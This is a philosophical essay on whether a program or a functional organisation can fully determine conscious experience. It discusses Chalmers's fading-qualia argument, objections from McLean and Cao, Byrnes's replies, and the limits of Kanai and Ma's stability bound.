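Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. A grain is fine enough if it determines how the system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of neurons probably qualifies.

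Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of a brain has no experiences. If surgeons turn the brain into the copy one neuron at a time, experience must either vanish suddenly when they replace a particular neuron or fade along the way. Chalmers considers a sudden disappearance very unlikely. To illustrate fading, he imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only something like tepid pink and murky brown. Joe reasons as well as anyone, so Chalmers finds it implausible that he could be so wrong about his own experience.

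Chalmers uses a second thought experiment to argue that the copy's experiences would also be of the same kind. If the copy saw blue where the original saw red, somewhere in the series two brains that differ in at most a tenth of their parts would have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup circuit and switch back and forth. The person's experience would keep changing, but they would notice nothing, because their functional organisation would stay the same. This argument doesn't rule out differences too small to notice, so by itself it supports the claim that the experiences would be very similar, but not Chalmers's principle that they would be identical.

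Both thought experiments rely on the subject's judgements. McLean (2024), in *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, repeats Eric Schwitzgebel's objection that Chalmers has an "audience problem". The people he needs to persuade already doubt that a silicon person's reports are evidence of experience, so they have no reason to trust the reports of someone who is half silicon.

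McLean also doubts that suitable chips are possible. Neurons exchange chemicals as well as electrical signals, and a cell's response can depend on when and where those chemicals arrive. A chip would need detectors for every kind of neurotransmitter all over its surface, and it would have to work out their effects as quickly as a neuron does. It would also have to make new neurotransmitters to release, probably by recycling those it received. McLean suggests that a chip that did all this may simply be a neuron.

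Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. If silicon can't do a neuron's job, a silicon brain doesn't have the original's organisation, so his principle doesn't apply to it. If glia (the brain's other main type of cell) also play a role, they belong to the organisation and surgeons would have to replace them too. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with the actual laws of nature allowing only systems made of neurons, glia and the like to be conscious. The principle could therefore be true even if no other material could share a brain's organisation at any suitable level.

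### McLean's doubts about a software level

McLean distinguishes two versions of computational functionalism. On the theoretical version, a perfect atom-level computer simulation of a brain would have the same experience as the brain. McLean rejects this version because he thinks what a system computes depends on how we describe it. On the practical version, a coarser simulation would be enough, and a classical computer small enough to fit on the Earth's surface could run it in real time. He rejects this version because he doubts that brains have the abstract level it requires, between behaviour and biophysics.

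That level would have to be causally closed, which for McLean means that lower-level details affect it only through a narrow range of inputs. This is similar to lumpability, except that McLean allows degrees of closure. A computer chip has such a level, but McLean sees no reason for brains to have evolved a separation between software and hardware, since it would use extra energy and brains don't need to download new programs. He adds that neural firing is sensitive to many biophysical details, including the paths of neurotransmitters and the activity of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

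The evolutionary argument may explain why brains can't swap programs, but a system can have an abstract level without that ability. A gas, for example, has a temperature even though nothing selected for it. The sensitivity of neurons to fine detail is better evidence against a suitable abstract level in the brain, and much of the online discussion of McLean's essay was about which kinds of sensitivity matter.

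Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, replied that algorithms can have inputs, including random ones. His example was Markov chain Monte Carlo, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. If the true answer is 8.00, one series of random numbers might give 7.98 and another 8.01, each with a margin of error of 0.03. If the computer gets its random numbers from a wind gauge, reproducing one exact run would require an extraordinarily detailed simulation of the atmosphere, but the computer is still running the algorithm at a level above atoms and electrons. Byrnes thinks the same is true of a brain when thermal noise slightly changes a train of thought.

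McLean agreed about noise and used temperature to illustrate his worry. Suppose the temperature in a brain varies between 38 and 39°C. If a simulation works with the temperature fixed at 38.5°C, or with random values in that range, McLean counts the level as closed. But if the brain uses systematic patterns in the temperature, the simulation has to model the flow of heat, and the level isn't closed.

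This makes the dispute partly empirical, because researchers can look for systematic effects of fine details. However, another of Byrnes's examples shows that some systematic effects may not matter. In this example, the neurons that represent "banana" happen to have a slight influence on those that represent "Red Army", so once every five years or so, thinking about bananas makes a person think about the Red Army. This cross-talk is systematic, not random noise, because it is a lasting feature of the brain's structure. Byrnes argues that a surgeon could remove it and leave the same person, so an abstract description could omit it and still be adequate.

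Byrnes took the word "adequacy" from another participant, who had suggested that an adequate abstraction captures all the relevant features of the physical description. Byrnes's standard of relevance is roughly usefulness. He expects that whenever some part of a brain does something useful, people can understand what it does and write code that does the same, and that this covers everything that makes him who he is. That standard is sensible for preserving a person. But the thought of the Red Army is presumably as conscious as any other thought when it occurs, so a description that omits the cross-talk gets that experience wrong. Byrnes avoids taking a position on whether consciousness is a well-defined notion, but a realist about consciousness needs a standard that applies to experience itself.

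McLean applies a stricter standard by requiring the simulation to have the same experience as the brain. He concludes that if their experiences differ, a program can't fully determine experience. This follows only if the brain and the simulation run the same program. A simulation that omits the cross-talk runs a slightly different program, so a functionalist should expect its experience to differ slightly too. McLean acknowledges that his arguments are much weaker against the claim that the two experiences would be similar.

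His limit on the size of the computer matters to people who hope to upload their minds, but a definition of functionalism should not include it, because functionalism could be true even if the right level of description were too detailed for any computer on Earth to simulate.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao 2022) gives a fuller biological case. Philosophers often picture the brain as a network of cells that exchange all-or-nothing electrical pulses, called spikes. Cao argues that many other kinds of brain activity are crucial to how the brain works. The table lists some of her examples, along with electric fields, and gives something a functionalist could add to the network to include each one.

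| Omission | Why spikes and connections don't capture it | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Nitric oxide | This gas diffuses through tissue and isn't confined to synapses | Its concentration at each place |
| ATP | Cells use it as fuel but also as a signal | Each cell's energy supply and ATP release |
| Dopamine | It affects blood flow as well as neural activity | Its concentration in each region |
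| Astrocytes, a type of glia | They help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses | A unit for each astrocyte |
| Dendrites, the branches of neurons | They can produce local spikes that rarely affect the rest of the cell | Several units for each neuron |
| Electric fields | Their effects depend on where cells are, not only on how they connect | The field at each place |

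These examples are evidence that a wiring diagram doesn't completely describe a brain, and therefore evidence against Albert's assumption if "local behaviour" covers only signals along connections. They don't show that brains have no abstract level, because an abstract description could include what the wiring diagram leaves out. Byrnes expects an adequate simulation to include dendritic spikes, gene expression and astrocytes.

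Cao's main concern is that each addition to the description makes it harder for other materials to satisfy it. A replacement cell that has to release ATP, respond to it and depend on it for energy is already much like a living cell. McLean quotes her comparison with a bicycle chain, which can't be made of Swiss cheese because cheese lacks the necessary physical properties. Cao thinks the brain's functions constrain its materials even more tightly, because evolution has entangled the brain's metabolism with its information processing.

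Cao's position is still functionalist. Pelczar explains in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that Ned Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness besides its function, whereas Cao thinks biology is necessary only because nothing else can perform the function. If Cao is right, a definition by abstract descriptions could be correct even though only brains and very similar tissue would ever satisfy the description of a brain.

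Cao's examples concern the full range of a brain's functions, and she is more hopeful about particular abilities. She acknowledges that for a few quite sophisticated ones, models can already simulate a species' typical responses within a plausible margin of error. A model that covers only a few hundred milliseconds may also be able to ignore many of the processes by which neurons modify themselves, but these processes become important for learning and memory. A simplified model can therefore be adequate for describing how a person recognises a face but not for describing that person's mind over a year.

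Cao also quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who sees a reason for optimism in the way living things keep functioning despite constant disturbance. The patterns that persist, like the spiral of a tornado, may be visible only at an intermediate level and not in individual cells or small circuits. Cao agrees that descriptions at this level would be useful for explanation, but she and Chirimuuta may disagree about whether other materials could satisfy any of them. The persistence of a pattern does not settle this, because a tornado's spiral survives the constant replacement of its air with more air but would not survive its replacement with sand.

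We should also judge a simplified model's predictions against how consistently the neurons themselves respond, since a neuron rarely responds to the same stimulus in exactly the same way twice. A model that predicts 78% of a neuron's spikes has captured nearly everything predictable if two recordings under the same conditions share only 80% of their spikes, but it is missing a great deal if they share 99%. A model that fits neurons under laboratory conditions also may not fit the brain. Cao notes that neurons grown in a dish have unusual sets of receptors, and that neurons in slices of brain tissue are much more likely to oscillate than those in a living brain.

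The same approach could test QRI's objection about fields. A neuron's voltage typically has to rise about 10 to 20 millivolts above its resting level before the neuron fires. If a field raised the voltage by half a millivolt, most resting neurons would stay silent, but one already close to firing might fire earlier. Even an effect this small could matter, because a field can systematically affect many neurons at once. Researchers could check whether including the field improves a model's predictions for new recordings. If it didn't, QRI's prediction that people with replaced neurons would die would look doubtful. If it did, we would have learned only that a functionalist description should include the field's effects, not that experience depends on the field itself.

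### How close a match has to be

No abstract description fits a brain exactly, so a definition needs some tolerance for error. Pelczar's definition of mainstream functionalism describes the brain at the level of neurons. It covers approximate matches by requiring that systems with similar organisation have "correspondingly similar" mental properties. To make this precise, we need a measure of how much two organisations differ and a limit on how much they may differ.

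Whether a description passes can depend on the choice of distance. For the description that omits the link between bananas and the Red Army, one possible distance is the average error in the probability of a Red Army thought on a given day. Five years contain about 1,800 days, so the error is roughly 0.0005. Another possible distance is the largest error in any state of the brain. In the few seconds before the link takes effect, the thought is certain to occur, but the description assigns it a probability of almost 0, so the error is close to 1. With a threshold of 0.01, the description is adequate by the first measure but not the second.

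The average seems closer to Byrnes's judgement, but under it the loss of a childhood memory that someone recalls once every five years would also count as negligible. To keep the memory and discard the cross-talk, the distance would have to give more weight to what the brain has learned. The definition would then depend on which processes count as learning, as well as on what the brain does.

The approximate preservation theorem of Kanai and Ma leaves the choice of distance open. Let *d* be a distance between the organisations of two systems, and *e* a distance between their experiences. Kanai and Ma call experience stable, for a given class of systems, if there is a positive constant *L* such that for any two systems *P*₁ and *P*₂ in the class,

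*e*(*P*₁, *P*₂) ≤ *L* × *d*(*P*₁, *P*₂)

Under that assumption, if an artificial system *M* is within a distance ε of a brain *B*, their experiences differ by less than *L*ε. This theorem holds because *e*(*B*, *M*) ≤ *L* × *d*(*B*, *M*) < *L*ε. Kanai and Ma describe it as immediate from the stability assumption. Anyone who doubts that a close copy of a brain would have a similar experience will doubt the assumption for the same reason.

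The theorem also puts no limit on the size of *L*. Suppose we measure differences in experience on a scale from 0 to 1, and the copy's organisation is within 0.01 of the brain's. If *L* is 5, their experiences differ by at most 0.05. If *L* is 5,000, the limit is 50, which excludes nothing. For any finite class of systems, some value of *L* exists if systems at zero distance have the same experience, because we can divide *e* by *d* for every other pair and take the largest result. The existence of *L* therefore adds nothing to exact functionalism in such a class, and the bound is useful only if we know that *L* is small. To find that out for silicon copies, we would have to know how their experiences compare with ours.

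The assumption could fail if, as QRI holds, experience depends on the electromagnetic field. Two systems could then have almost the same organisation at the level of neurons but completely different experiences. Kanai and Ma reply that if small microphysical differences can produce large differences in experience, then *d* has to include the microphysical variables responsible. This keeps the theorem true, but we then can't choose *d* without already knowing what experience depends on.

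Another participant in the discussion of McLean's essay offered some independent evidence for stability: people remain conscious through considerable changes in brain chemistry, and even after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain. This suggests that consciousness doesn't depend on every detail of the brain. But the remaining tissue is still living brain, with its chemistry and fields, so these cases provide little evidence about silicon. They also concern whether someone is conscious, whereas the bound is meant to cover what the experience is like.

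Chalmers gives a more general reason in his argument against the sudden disappearance of experience, where he observes that all known fundamental laws make one quantity depend continuously on another. But continuity is weaker than stability. Suppose a difference in experience equals the square root of the difference in organisation. A difference of 0.0001 in organisation then gives a difference of 0.01 in experience, which is 100 times as large, and a difference of 0.00000001 gives 0.0001, which is 10,000 times as large. The ratio grows without limit as the differences shrink, so no value of *L* works, even though the dependence is continuous.

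Stability also conflicts with the idea that consciousness is all-or-nothing. Suppose that *e* is 1 when only one of two systems is conscious and 0 otherwise. If the systems are less than 1/*L* apart, *e* must be less than 1 and therefore 0, so either both are conscious or neither is. If a series of changes smaller than 1/*L* leads from a living brain to a thermostat, then the thermostat is conscious too. To avoid this, a functionalist has to exclude some of these systems from the class to which stability applies, or accept that consciousness comes in degrees.
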